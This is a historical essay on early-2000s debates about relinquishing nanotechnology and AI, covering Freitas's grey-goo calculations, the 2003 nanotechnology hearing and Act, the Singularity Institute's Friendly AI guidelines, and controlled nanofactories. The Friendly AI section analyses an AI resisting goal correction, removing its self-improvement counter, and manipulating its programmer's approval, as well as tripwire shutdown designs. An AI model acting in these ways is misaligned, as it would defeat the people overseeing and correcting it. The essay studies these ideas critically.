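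The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could correctly choose which technologies to give up. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him asking whether cars have, on balance, been good or bad for society. If people cannot settle this with decades of hindsight, he argued, they cannot judge technologies that do not exist yet. He also pointed out that faster chips need not become smarter, let alone copy themselves, which challenges Joy's timetable. The comparison with cars is less convincing, because a society can reasonably refuse a small chance of extinction without adding up all the benefits.

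### Reynolds on prohibition, military control and modest regulation

Glenn Reynolds, the law professor who had taken part in the Monterey workshop, treated the dispute as a choice between policies in a study published in November 2002 by the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank in California. He also sat on Foresight's board, according to UPI's *Nano research should study consequences* (2002). The longer version of the study, *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, examines the likely consequences of three approaches: prohibition, restriction to the military, and modest regulation combined with civilian research.

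The Singularity Institute also opposed relinquishment. Reynolds rejected prohibition for much the same reason as the Guidelines. Freitas and Merkle later divided this argument into two premises: that attempts to block the research will fail, and that they will mainly slow the responsible groups who would otherwise build defences. The second premise matters more, since a ban that merely failed would leave the world no worse off. It holds only if defence needs a long head start and would work once ready.

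Military control would keep the technology away from small firms and amateurs. But armed forces would develop weapons first, and their secrecy would remove the safeguard Reynolds trusted most, that outside colleagues would notice misconduct. Joy would not have recommended military control either. He wrote that the new technologies did not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, and he found it hard to imagine keeping them in national laboratories.

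The remaining option was modest regulation and a responsible professional culture. According to Silicon Semiconductor, Reynolds drew on the history of technologies from atomic energy to recombinant DNA. He warned that overregulation can lead to underregulation, because officials hesitate to enforce a rule so strict that it would close an industry. He also argued that strict rules for new risks can increase the total risk, for example by keeping an older, more dangerous product in use.

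These arguments are good ones for ordinary industrial hazards, where a regulator can start with light rules and tighten them after an accident. But they depend on the first accident being survivable. Recombinant DNA, the most encouraging of Reynolds's precedents, turned out to be far less dangerous than biologists had feared, so its history does not show how well modest rules work when a technology is as dangerous as feared.

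### How fast could replicators consume the biosphere?

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Robert Freitas (2000) tried to replace the general claims about grey goo with numbers. He used "ecophagy" to mean the consumption of the living environment. He thought that machines capable of it would need long and deliberate development and were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", but his calculation assumes that somebody has built them.

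He estimated that all living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. About 23 per cent of this is carbon, the main material for the diamond-like machines that Drexler had designed, so the biosphere could become about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. The smallest plausible replicator has some 70 million atoms, weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and takes about 100 seconds to copy itself. If every part starts work as soon as it is finished, the population grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.72, every 100 seconds. The total mass has to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³², which takes 76 periods of 100 seconds, or just over two hours.

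Freitas then looked for anything that would slow this down. Distance would not, because although replicators drifting on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the Earth, an attacker could cut this to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites. Shortages of certain elements would slow copying somewhat. Drexler's designs contain much more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a designer might avoid the problem.

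He found a stricter limit in waste heat. Machines that break down living matter and build diamond from it get hot, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature *T*. Freitas subtracted the power that the surface already absorbs from sunlight and obtained the shortest possible time for the last doubling:

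*t* = *E* ÷ (2.8 × 10⁷ *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷) seconds

Here *E* is the heat released during that doubling, in joules. Freitas used Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram for machines not designed to save energy, which makes *E* about 5 × 10²³ joules for the whole biosphere. If the replicators avoid notice by warming the planet only 4 °C, from 281 to 285 kelvins in his simplified model, the surface radiates about 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts. The replicators supply about 10¹⁶ watts of this, and sunlight supplies the rest. Dividing *E* by the replicators' share gives about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months. Faster replicators would make the Earth hotter, as these rounded results show.

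| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | about 20 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Heat barely limits the replicators' growth at first. If they copy themselves every 100 seconds and stay below 300 kelvins, they can grow freely until they weigh 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001 per cent of the biosphere. By the growth formula, this takes less than two hours if they start in enough places. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months, because each must last about twice as long as the one before. Freitas concluded that satellites could detect the heat and that defenders would have time to respond.

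The 20-month figure in his summary is less certain than it looks. It covers only the last doubling, and by his own rule the whole heat-limited phase would last about twice as long, or more than three years. But his value for *E* assumes 100 megajoules for every kilogram of the biosphere, although less than a quarter of that mass would become machines, and a lower value would shorten all the times in proportion. The efficiency of the machines matters even more. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, and replicators that efficient could finish the last doubling in about 17 minutes without boiling the water around them. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and noted that plants and other organisms use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

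### Darkened skies and the defence against them

Freitas's other scenarios are less reassuring. In one, replicators float in the air, take their carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. Starting from a single machine, and ignoring the time they need to spread, they would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2 days. Darkness would follow the first measurable dimming by about three and a half hours, although sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning. Freitas proposed launching 88 kilograms of defensive robots from each of a million sites, carrying a fine net that would cover the whole Earth and sweep the air clean in about 24 hours. This defence would require building and positioning the robots in advance.

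An attacker might also let replicators multiply undetected and then order them all to destroy living tissue at once. To catch them in time, Freitas considered having tiny robots inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. This would take about 10²¹ robots, which would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, about 0.1 per cent of the power people generated at the time.

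His first policy recommendation was an immediate international moratorium on non-biological artificial life, which he defined as autonomous replicators that forage for their own materials. The moratorium would still allow computer simulations and safer designs such as broadcast replicators. He also called for constant infrared satellite surveillance of the Earth's surface and a long-term research programme on defences. He was an engineer who wanted molecular nanotechnology to succeed, and his moratorium was a narrow relinquishment much like Kurzweil's.

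Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for "providing hard numbers in a debate which has too often been about generalities", but had several concerns about the paper. Another participant in the same online discussion argued that the paper did not show a safe path to nanotechnology even if every detail was right, and that armies would use the technology to make better jet fighters and large numbers of nuclear weapons long before anyone could attack the biosphere. Freitas and Merkle report Joy's objection that any nanomachine shield would be too dangerous to deploy. Freitas's preference for defensive robots that could not copy themselves answers part of this objection, but somebody could still misuse a system able to enter every living cell.

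### The hearing of April 2003

The dispute reached Congress while the House Committee on Science was considering a bill to fund nanotechnology research. By then Michael Crichton had published *Prey* (2002), a novel about a swarm of intelligent, self-replicating nanorobots that hunts people. The committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) reprints the background paper that its staff wrote for the hearing of 9 April 2003. The staff cited both Joy's article and the novel, and added that many experts thought Joy's predictions belonged in science fiction.

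The committee heard four witnesses: Kurzweil; Christine Peterson of Foresight; Vicki Colvin, a Rice University chemist who studied how existing nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment; and Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. In her testimony, *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Peterson warned that the societal effects of nanotechnology might become the most difficult issue for policymakers in the coming decades. Winner (2003) wrote afterwards that he had been the only witness to ask whether nanotechnology deserved support at all, compared with other national needs. He suggested panels of ordinary citizens as one way to assess the technology. Lifeboat Foundation quotes his explanation that people with doubts about a technology tend to speak "later and more hesitantly" than its promoters.

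None of the members whose opening statements appear in the record proposed relinquishment. The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, did not share the fear of grey goo but worried that the debate itself might turn into grey goo. Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat, said that scientists could not simply ask the public to trust them. Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican, attacked groups that wanted a moratorium. Some of those groups had probably learned of the danger from Joy, since his essay introduced many watchdog groups to it, as Hughes (2007) points out in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*.

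Brad Sherman, a California Democrat on the committee, was more concerned about superhuman AI than about grey goo. He feared that nanotechnology would help people create minds more capable than their own. Joy had also argued that molecular circuits would supply the computing power for intelligent robots.

### What Congress put into the Act

The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which Congress passed at the end of the year, includes a concern similar to Sherman's. The Act set up a national research programme, and section 2(b)(10) requires the programme to ensure that "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" are considered as nanotechnology develops. The section names two of these concerns, "the potential use of nanotechnology in enhancing human intelligence" and its use "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

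The programme must meet this requirement by funding research on such concerns, including them in the work of its research centres and holding public discussions. The suggested forms of discussion include Winner's citizens' panels. The money for research on societal effects was a change, because in 2001 the National Science Foundation had invited proposals on the subject as part of its nanotechnology funding but received few and funded none.

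Section 5(c) also ordered a single study of whether nanotechnology needed "standards, guidelines, or strategies" for its responsible development. The section lists self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence and AI as topics for the study. The final law thus kept much of what Foresight had asked Congress to examine. Freitas and Merkle's account of the law is incomplete because it mentions only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

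The clause on AI was still in the U.S. Code (2018) fifteen years later, but it never required anyone to stop or change a project. It calls for consideration, and does not define human capacity or specify what should happen if an AI comes close to exceeding it. In the same Act, Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years.

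## The Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI: 2000 to 2004

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence had already published design rules for AI that exceeds human capacity when Congress wrote its clause on such AI in 2003. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher barely out of his teens, had founded the small non-profit in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Unlike Foresight, which wrote its rules mainly for other people's laboratories, the Singularity Institute intended to build a seed AI itself, so its rules were also a plan for its own project.

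The Singularity Institute's guidelines began in September 2000, when Yudkowsky interrupted a paper on how to build an AI to write a short supplement on how to make one safe. When the Institute circulated a draft for comment the following spring, the supplement was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out on 15 June. Drexler, by then chairman of the Foresight Institute, wrote a line of praise for the front.

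The institute also issued a much shorter text, the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI, which recommends practices for anyone developing such a system. The edition of the book that MIRI now distributes links only to an archived copy of the Guidelines. Their main ideas are better known from the book, which explains the reasoning behind them, and from a critique that quotes several recommendations by number.

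In *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, the institute described a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. Yudkowsky wanted this to remain true however capable the AI became. He thought a seed AI might go very quickly from human ability to far beyond it, which he called a hard takeoff. He therefore rejected any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, and he assumed nobody could confine it by force. Vinge had raised the same objection to Drexler's idea of confining a superhuman AI.

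### Against Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's science-fiction stories made famous the solution of building laws into robots. The first of his laws forbids a robot to harm a human being. Most of the proposals Yudkowsky heard were of this kind, and they always included some feature that was supposed to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable". He called the outlook behind them the "adversarial attitude" because it treats the AI as a captive who will rebel at the first opportunity.

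Yudkowsky thought the fear that an AI would rebel against its makers came from imagining a human in the machine's place. He argued that humans resent being dominated because their ancestors lived in tribes, where overthrowing the chief could bring food and mates. An AI has no such ancestry, so he thought it would not resent its makers unless someone worked hard to make it capable of resentment.

Yudkowsky also argued that no wording could make a law safe. He thought an AI was more likely to resemble a golem, the clay servant of folk tales, which may ruin a wish by taking it literally. He borrowed an example from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, in which a golem polishes dishes until they are as thin as paper. People who add more clauses to a law are instead trying to outwit a genie, which twists wishes out of malice. Someone who decides to cross a street doesn't worry about taking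 this to mean paving it over, because people understand their own intentions. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to have good intentions of its own, which it would understand just as well.

Finally, a seed AI reads and rewrites its own code. Sooner or later it would discover that people had put the law there and would judge the law as it judged anything else. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly," he wrote, "you've already lost." He still wanted safeguards, but he expected a well-designed AI to agree they were necessary, since it would know it could make mistakes.

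The point about resentment is sound but less reassuring than it seems. Yudkowsky showed with a simple example that a machine can resist its makers without resenting them.

### Goals as hypotheses

Suppose that an AI has three ultimate goals and its programmers want to delete the third. If the AI prevents the change, its future self will pursue all three goals instead of two. That outcome is better by the AI's current goals, so it prevents the change. An AI that is certain of its goals therefore has a reason to stop anyone from correcting them, even when the programmers made a mistake.

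Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should treat its goals as uncertain descriptions of something outside itself. He called this external reference semantics. The AI would aim at Friendliness, whatever that turned out to be, and would regard its current description of Friendliness as its best guess. It would treat what the programmers said as evidence about whether the guess was right.

Yudkowsky worked through an example using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The AI is 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. It also knows roughly how often programmers comment on good and bad actions, and how often those comments are wrong. He imagined 100,000 possible worlds, divided as follows.

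| What the programmer says | Worlds where the action is Friendly | Worlds where it is not | Chance that it is Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "It is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single remark from these programmers is enough to overturn a belief the AI held with 90 per cent confidence. Their silence counts slightly in favour of the action, because they are more likely to speak up about bad actions than good ones.

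The uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to consult its programmers. If Friendliness might mean either of two things, and the AI has a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly alone but a 90 per cent chance after asking them, then asking serves its goal and preventing them from speaking would harm that goal. In one of Yudkowsky's invented conversations, a programmer tells the AI to love its mummy and daddy, and the AI takes this to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of him. An AI that is certain of its goals starts at once, but a better-designed AI recalls that it has misunderstood goals before and that a ten-second delay does very little harm, so it checks with him first.

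The design is harder to achieve than the arithmetic suggests, because if the programmers' approval raises the probabilities, the AI may come to pursue approval itself. In another of the conversations, the AI offers to rewire the programmer's brain so that he will be completely satisfied with its goals. Yudkowsky warned that attaching a number to a goal and calling it a probability does not prevent this.

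Correction also stops working once an AI can predict everything its programmers might say, because hearing them say it then provides no new evidence. Yudkowsky called this point the Bayesian Boundary. He hoped that an AI beyond it would follow the instructions that the programmers would have given for good reasons. But the AI would have to decide for itself which reasons were good, and by then it would be too powerful for anyone to overrule.

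### An AI that models its makers' mistakes

An AI that learns from its programmers needs a reason to trust them, and at first its only reason is that they told it to. Yudkowsky accepted that this is circular. If the AI has any independent reason to suspect them, nothing they say can remove that suspicion, because untrustworthy programmers would say the same thing.

He proposed that the AI should model the process that created it, from the programmers' ways of thinking through their plans and keystrokes to its own code, so that it could look for places where the process had gone wrong. He called this causal validity semantics, and it was the fifth design recommendation in the Guidelines.

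The AI would first learn about typing errors. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects it, which can teach the AI that the programmer has an intention and that what he types can accidentally differ from it. Next it would learn about errors of fact, when a programmer gives an instruction because he believes something false. Eventually it would consider errors in the programmers' philosophy or in the design of its goal system. If the programmers told it the whole design had been a mistake, it should rewrite itself as they ought to have written it.

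This was also meant to stop the AI from deciding that humans were hopelessly wrong and acting on its own. Its idea of having a purpose came from humans, so if their thinking was worthless, its conclusions about its purpose would be worthless too. Yudkowsky's principle was that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. He admitted that this creates a problem, because each valid cause then needs an earlier valid cause, and the chain runs back to a time before any minds existed. He wrote that he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

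In practice, the AI also needs a standard for recognising moral errors, which are harder to identify than typing errors. Yudkowsky tried to supply one by dividing the human mind into three layers. The "panhuman" layer holds the complex features that at least 99 per cent of people share, and the "Gaussian" layer holds abilities and emotions that vary in strength. The third layer holds personal beliefs, and the AI would disregard those of its programmers. It would combine the other two layers across all of humanity. Selfish desires should largely cancel out, because each person favours somebody different, while altruism should add up, like the waves in a laser beam.

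Combining all of humanity cancels out pure selfishness, but it would also strengthen prejudices that most people share. If nearly everyone is inclined to distrust outsiders, that inclination would grow stronger. Yudkowsky expected the AI to correct such faults as it refined its philosophy, but to do that it would again need to know what counts as a fault.

### Controlled ascent

A seed AI might improve itself faster than its programmers could teach it about Friendliness. Yudkowsky was troubled that nobody had considered this when Douglas Lenat first ran Eurisko, an early program that could modify its own rules of thumb. The risk was tiny, but the physicists who built the atomic bomb had taken seriously a supposed three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere and written a paper to rule it out. Eurisko was safe only because a hard takeoff happened to be impossible.

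He therefore recommended a "controlled ascent", in which the AI slows down while the programmers catch up. For a simple system, this requires only a counter. Suppose the program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, it stops improving itself and alerts the programmers. If the count still reaches 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down. The counter must check after every improvement, because a fast computer could improve itself a great deal in an hour.

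In a more general version, the counter records improvements that nobody has reviewed. Programmers who approve the day's changes each evening will never trigger it in normal use. They could take a two-week holiday, since the 14,000 improvements made in that time would be well below the limit. The AI would still stop if its rate of improvement suddenly rose while they were away.

Any programmer could write a counter of this kind with little effort, which makes it the most practical proposal in the book. But it measures the number of improvements, not their importance. An AI might become dangerous through its first 10,000 changes or through a single very good one. A more advanced AI might also find the counter in its code and remove it as a bug, or see that something was holding it back and object.

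Yudkowsky therefore wanted an advanced AI to have its own reason to stop improving itself. It would normally value self-improvement because a more capable AI could do more good, but it would also believe that improvement without outside guidance might damage its goals. In his illustration, further improvement is worth +1,000 to the AI until it reaches 50,000 unreviewed changes, when the value drops to −100, then to −10,000 at 51,000 changes. A hidden shutdown at 51,050 changes would be the last resort.

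The pause had to be short compared with the project's lead over its rivals, because otherwise a careless project would finish first. Yudkowsky also doubted that the public should know about the pause, because he feared "a global apocalyptic panic" unless society had become used to the idea. He hoped that a project in this position would call an adviser whom the institute planned to employ. The adviser would tell nobody else, not even him, so a handful of programmers would settle the future of humanity in secret.

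### Why AI should come before nanotechnology

In the policy chapter, Yudkowsky classed AI as an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. He nevertheless wanted to speed up its development. He argued that AI is the only dangerous technology that people could give a conscience, and that a Friendly AI could then help with the others, for example by working on defences against replicators while refusing to design weapons. He thought safe nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe, so it was better to face AI first.

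He also expected delay to make AI more dangerous. More powerful computers let programmers rely on brute force, so building an AI takes less insight, but making it Friendly takes as much as before. While AI was still barely possible, only the best researchers could build it, and he thought they were the most likely to understand the danger. Later, an ordinary programmer might manage it, and with enough computing power AI might even appear by accident.

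He called the resulting policy selective support, which meant choosing the technology you consider safer and helping it to arrive first. Unlike a ban, it can have some effect without political power or general agreement. The institute applied it by starting its own AI project and trying to persuade other projects to adopt its ideas.

The argument assumes that the favoured project will succeed. If nobody can work out how to make an AI Friendly, faster progress only brings an unfriendly AI sooner. Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of the AI, but he had no evidence for this beyond his own theory. AI also had no real competitor in the race, since molecular nanotechnology still does not exist.

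Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of the word "we" in discussing relinquishment, because humanity cannot act as a single person. If it could, he wrote, it could end world hunger more easily than it could relinquish a technology. He suggested that supporters of relinquishment should begin by getting rid of all nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. Like Foresight's drafters, he expected a ban to favour those who ignored it. He also thought that better computers would let ever smaller groups build AI.

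He thought that people supported bans because they wanted to avoid risk altogether. They might prefer a plan with a 5 per cent chance of removing the danger and a 95 per cent chance of leaving a 90 per cent risk of extinction to a plan with a fixed 20 per cent risk, even though the first plan's total risk is 85.5 per cent. He made up these figures, and different ones could favour a ban. The institute, under its later name MIRI, called for a halt to advanced AI.

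### Why an inspector cannot check a mind

Foresight had hoped that its voluntary rules would one day support a legal framework, but Yudkowsky did not want Congress to pass his into law. He expected politicians to choose the rules that sounded most plausible, which would be unbreakable Asimov laws. They would probably regard his own designs as loopholes, because they let the AI revise its goals. He thought a review board would help only if there were so many leading projects that at least one understood the problem less well than the board did. He preferred to rely on the most advanced projects attracting the best researchers.

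He also thought such a law would be unenforceable, and compared his recommendations with the Foresight Guidelines to show why. Foresight wanted any replicator that carried its own blueprint to keep it encrypted, which he considered relatively easy to verify. He thought an inspector could also check, with more difficulty, whether an AI used external reference semantics, but not whether it truly shared its makers' aims or whether the programmers had been honest with themselves when they taught it.

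Some earlier AI projects had advertised the same "parallel neural architecture" as the human brain, but an earthworm's brain has it too, so a matching feature proves little. Yudkowsky also compared the problem to a law requiring programmers to write modular code (code in separate, self-contained parts). A programmer who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge a project as a whole, with tests and lists of features to help them.

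The comparison makes nanotechnology look easier to make safe than it was. A device could comply with Foresight's encryption rule and still mutate if it used the wrong cipher. The rule against replicators that can copy themselves in nature would also be hard to check without releasing one. Still, an engineer could at least study the machine's fuel and parts to predict what it would do, whereas nobody knew how to do this for an AI's intentions.

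If outside inspectors cannot tell whether an AI is Friendly, the people who built it may not be able to tell either, and they have a stronger motive to believe that it is. Yudkowsky used this problem as an argument against regulation, but it is at least as good an argument against trusting the most advanced project.

### Hibbard's critique and Yudkowsky's reply

The most detailed objections came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had written a book on superintelligent machines. He posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) to two online discussion groups on 9 May 2003. One group had recently discussed the congressional testimony on nanotechnology, and Hibbard had noticed its members' reluctance to accept regulation.

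Hibbard's main complaint was that the institute ignored politics. He thought individual researchers might have the crucial ideas, but the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers that only companies and governments could afford. The owners would choose the AIs' values, which would be profit for companies, and political and military power for governments. He did not trust the researchers to prevent this, because their employers could buy their work and the American government had seized research on cryptography in the 1970s. He wanted a public movement to demand regulation, and an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, as agencies already did for cars, household chemicals and pollution.

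Hibbard also found that the Guidelines set no rigorous standard for their key terms, including "valid", "good", "programmers' intentions" and "mistaken" beliefs, so a wealthy organisation could interpret them to suit itself. The book's definition of Friendliness did not help, because only a superintelligent AI could know humanity well enough to apply it. Until an AI reached that level, it would learn from whatever values its programmers had chosen. Finally, he considered Bayesian reasoning, without sensory experience and learning from rewards, too narrow a model of intelligence.

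Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), followed within hours. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident. He argued that a company that tried to build a superintelligence to maximise its profits would not get rich, because it would not understand the problem well enough to survive. People who fought over an AI's values were therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Anyone skilled enough to give an AI chosen values could just as easily give it fair ones.

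Yudkowsky believed that Hibbard was thinking of a powerful tool that does what its owner wants and improves gradually while everyone else's improves too. He was prepared to leave such systems to ordinary politics. His own concern was an AI that improved itself so quickly that the first one would decide everything. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, also suggested in the discussion that the two men disagreed mainly about speed.

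Yudkowsky agreed that the terms lacked rigorous definitions and called his own theory "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that he could not at that time produce rules that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the same rules themselves. He had no hope of forcing Friendly AI on people who opposed it, and thought it hard to teach even to people willing to give it a great deal of time. The Guidelines could therefore remind experts of what they already knew but could not protect anyone from a project run by non-experts.

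Hibbard was right about ownership, because companies now build the most powerful AI systems on computers that cost billions. But his proposed agency would need the same rigorous definitions he had found missing from the Guidelines, since it could not punish a company for giving an AI invalid values without defining "valid". The institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

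In his reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky argued that no single civilisation should fix its morality for the next billion years, because people in 1900 accepted things that now seem barbaric, and people in the future will probably think the same of what we accept today. He developed this idea a year later in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which revised the part of his theory that describes what a Friendly AI should aim for.

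Under the new proposal, the AI would try to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. "Extrapolated" refers to this forecast. For example, a man might ask for the left-hand box because he thinks it contains a diamond. If the diamond is in the right-hand box, he really wants that one. "Coherent" means the AI should act where these improved wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

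In 2001 the AI was supposed to start with its programmers' philosophy and refine it into an altruism based on traits that nearly everyone shares. In 2004 Yudkowsky no longer specified altruism as the result, but left the result to humanity's own wishes, suitably improved. This partly answers Hibbard, because an owner who adopted the method would have no values to choose and rivals would have less to fight over. It also deals better with shared prejudices, as long as they would disappear if people knew more.

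But somebody would still have to choose how to extrapolate, and different methods could give different answers. Learning more facts might change a person's mind in one way, and spending years among wiser companions might change it in another. People might also disagree with each other. If well-informed and thoughtful people still disagreed about whether to eat animals, the AI would have no instructions on the subject. Hibbard wrote a critique of this theory too.

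Coherent extrapolated volition also did not solve the problem of enforcement, because a company that wanted an AI to serve its own interests could ignore it. Yudkowsky treated the text as provisional. He joked that it should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added a note that the insight had taken two days. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) later judged it unlikely that any method could guarantee a Friendly AI, and looked for ways to improve the odds.

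## Controlled nanofactories and the rewritten Foresight Guidelines: 2002 to 2008

Foresight and the Singularity Institute had both left open who would enforce their rules. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder tried to answer that question for molecular manufacturing. They founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in New York in December 2002. Phoenix, its director of research, was an inventor who wrote about nanomedicine, and Treder had managed technology and communications companies. In its founding announcement, the center described its role as mainly educational but also promised workable proposals.

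A month later, Phoenix and Treder (2003) made the main proposal in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*. They objected that Reynolds had treated regulation as a single scale from full relinquishment to no restriction, and they wanted to regulate the means of production separately from the products. They wrote that a car built by nanotechnology could no more turn into grey goo than a steel car could, but that a molecular manufacturing machine could make weapons, replicators or anything else. Version 3.7 of the Foresight Guidelines had made the same distinction, but it would have limited the manufacturing tools to a few responsible developers. Phoenix and Treder wanted nearly everyone to have the tools, with built-in restrictions.

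### A factory that builds only approved designs

Their nanofactory would be about the size of a microwave oven. The machines that join molecules together, which they called fabricators, would sit in fixed positions inside it and feed small parts onto conveyor belts. Other machines would join these parts into larger ones in repeated stages, a process engineers call convergent assembly. If each stage joins eight cubes into one twice as wide, 20 stages turn blocks 200 nanometres across into a cube about 20 centimetres across. The fabricators would depend on the factory's power supply and could not work outside the factory.

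Phoenix and Treder put the security check at the single interface through which all instructions to the factory would pass. A central library would hold the approved designs and attach to each a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The factory would build nothing without a valid signature. Each design could also carry conditions. For example, only a doctor might be able to order a medical tool, and only the inventor could make an unfinished design.

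The factory would also need permission from a central controller for every job. It might have to stay connected all the time and disable itself permanently if the connection broke. It would report any attempt to open it, so that police could immediately arrest whoever tried. If engineers found a security flaw in one model, the controller could switch off every factory of that model. Phoenix and Treder considered a simpler machine with a fixed set of designs in its memory, but thought it would not be very useful and that someone might take it apart and reprogram it.

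Inventors would work with ready-made blocks several times smaller than a bacterium, each made of a billion atoms, 1,000 along each edge. A block might contain a motor or a computer but no machinery for building with molecules, so nobody could assemble the blocks into a new nanofactory. Software would check each design's energy, strength and computing power, and could approve many products without human help. Phoenix and Treder thought even children could safely invent robots this way.

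The size of the blocks offers limited protection. Drexler had allowed a billion atoms for an entire replicator, and Phoenix wrote in an August 2003 magazine article, *Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning*, that a single block could contain an assembler. The scheme's safety therefore depends on keeping assemblers out of the set of blocks that inventors may use.

The nanofactory would itself be an approved product, which owners could copy without limit because every copy would have the same lock.

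### Why grey goo came second

Phoenix thought that nobody would build grey goo by accident, because it would be hard to design. He also thought that companies and armies would not want it, because specialised machines that do not replicate would do any particular job better. Phoenix (2002) accepted in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* that some people might make it for fun, as others write computer viruses. But he and Treder called grey goo "a feeble weapon compared to what could be designed".

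They were more afraid of an arms race. A nanofactory could build and test a new weapon almost as soon as someone had designed it, then make it in large numbers. Phoenix argued in his 2003 article that rapid development would leave less opportunity for surveillance and more uncertainty about what an enemy could soon do. Nuclear programmes need years of work and large plants, which satellites can find. If a rival might produce its next weapons within weeks, in a building of any size, a government has more reason to attack before those weapons are ready.

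Trade might also stop discouraging war. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gave China as an example. The country then relied on more than $40 billion a year of foreign investment, much of it attracted by cheap manufacturing. The essay warned that if every customer could make the same goods at home, that investment would disappear, and the turmoil could lead to violence.

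The other great fear was a black market. Phoenix estimated that a tabletop factory might weigh two pounds and copy itself in about an hour from less than a dollar's worth of methanol. Smugglers would need to get only one small factory across a border, because it could make thousands of others, or a larger one. Phoenix concluded that smuggling would be impossible to prevent and that governments had to reduce demand for illegal factories instead. People with a free, legal factory that made almost everything they wanted would have little reason to buy an illegal one.

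Wide distribution was therefore a safety measure as well as a way to relieve poverty. Phoenix and Treder also hoped it would discourage a second development project, which they thought would be far easier and far more dangerous than the first. Foresight's proposal took the opposite approach, withholding advanced technology from people who rejected the rules. Wide distribution is the better approach to ordinary buyers, since most people who break copyright or customs rules want cheap goods, not weapons, but it does much less about people who want the products that the library excludes.

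### Guardians, traders and people who give things away

Phoenix did not think a single kind of organisation could run such a system. He distinguished three sets of ethics, two of them from the writer Jane Jacobs. Guardian ethics suit armies and police, which use force, value loyalty and refuse to trade. Commercial ethics suit companies, which avoid force and depend on honesty and efficiency. Phoenix added Information ethics for things that people can copy at almost no cost, such as the free operating system Linux, whose programmers publish their work and want recognition more than money.

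Phoenix argued that a nanofactory would need guardians, companies and volunteers. Guardians would prohibit certain weapons and drugs, companies would sell designs and collect royalties, and volunteers would give designs away, which would reduce the demand for illegal factories. Each group would do harm if it had sole charge. Guardians would restrict too much and create a black market, companies would neglect people who could not pay, and volunteers would publish things that should stay secret. Phoenix also warned against combining the three in one body, because he expected it to apply the wrong rules to a problem.

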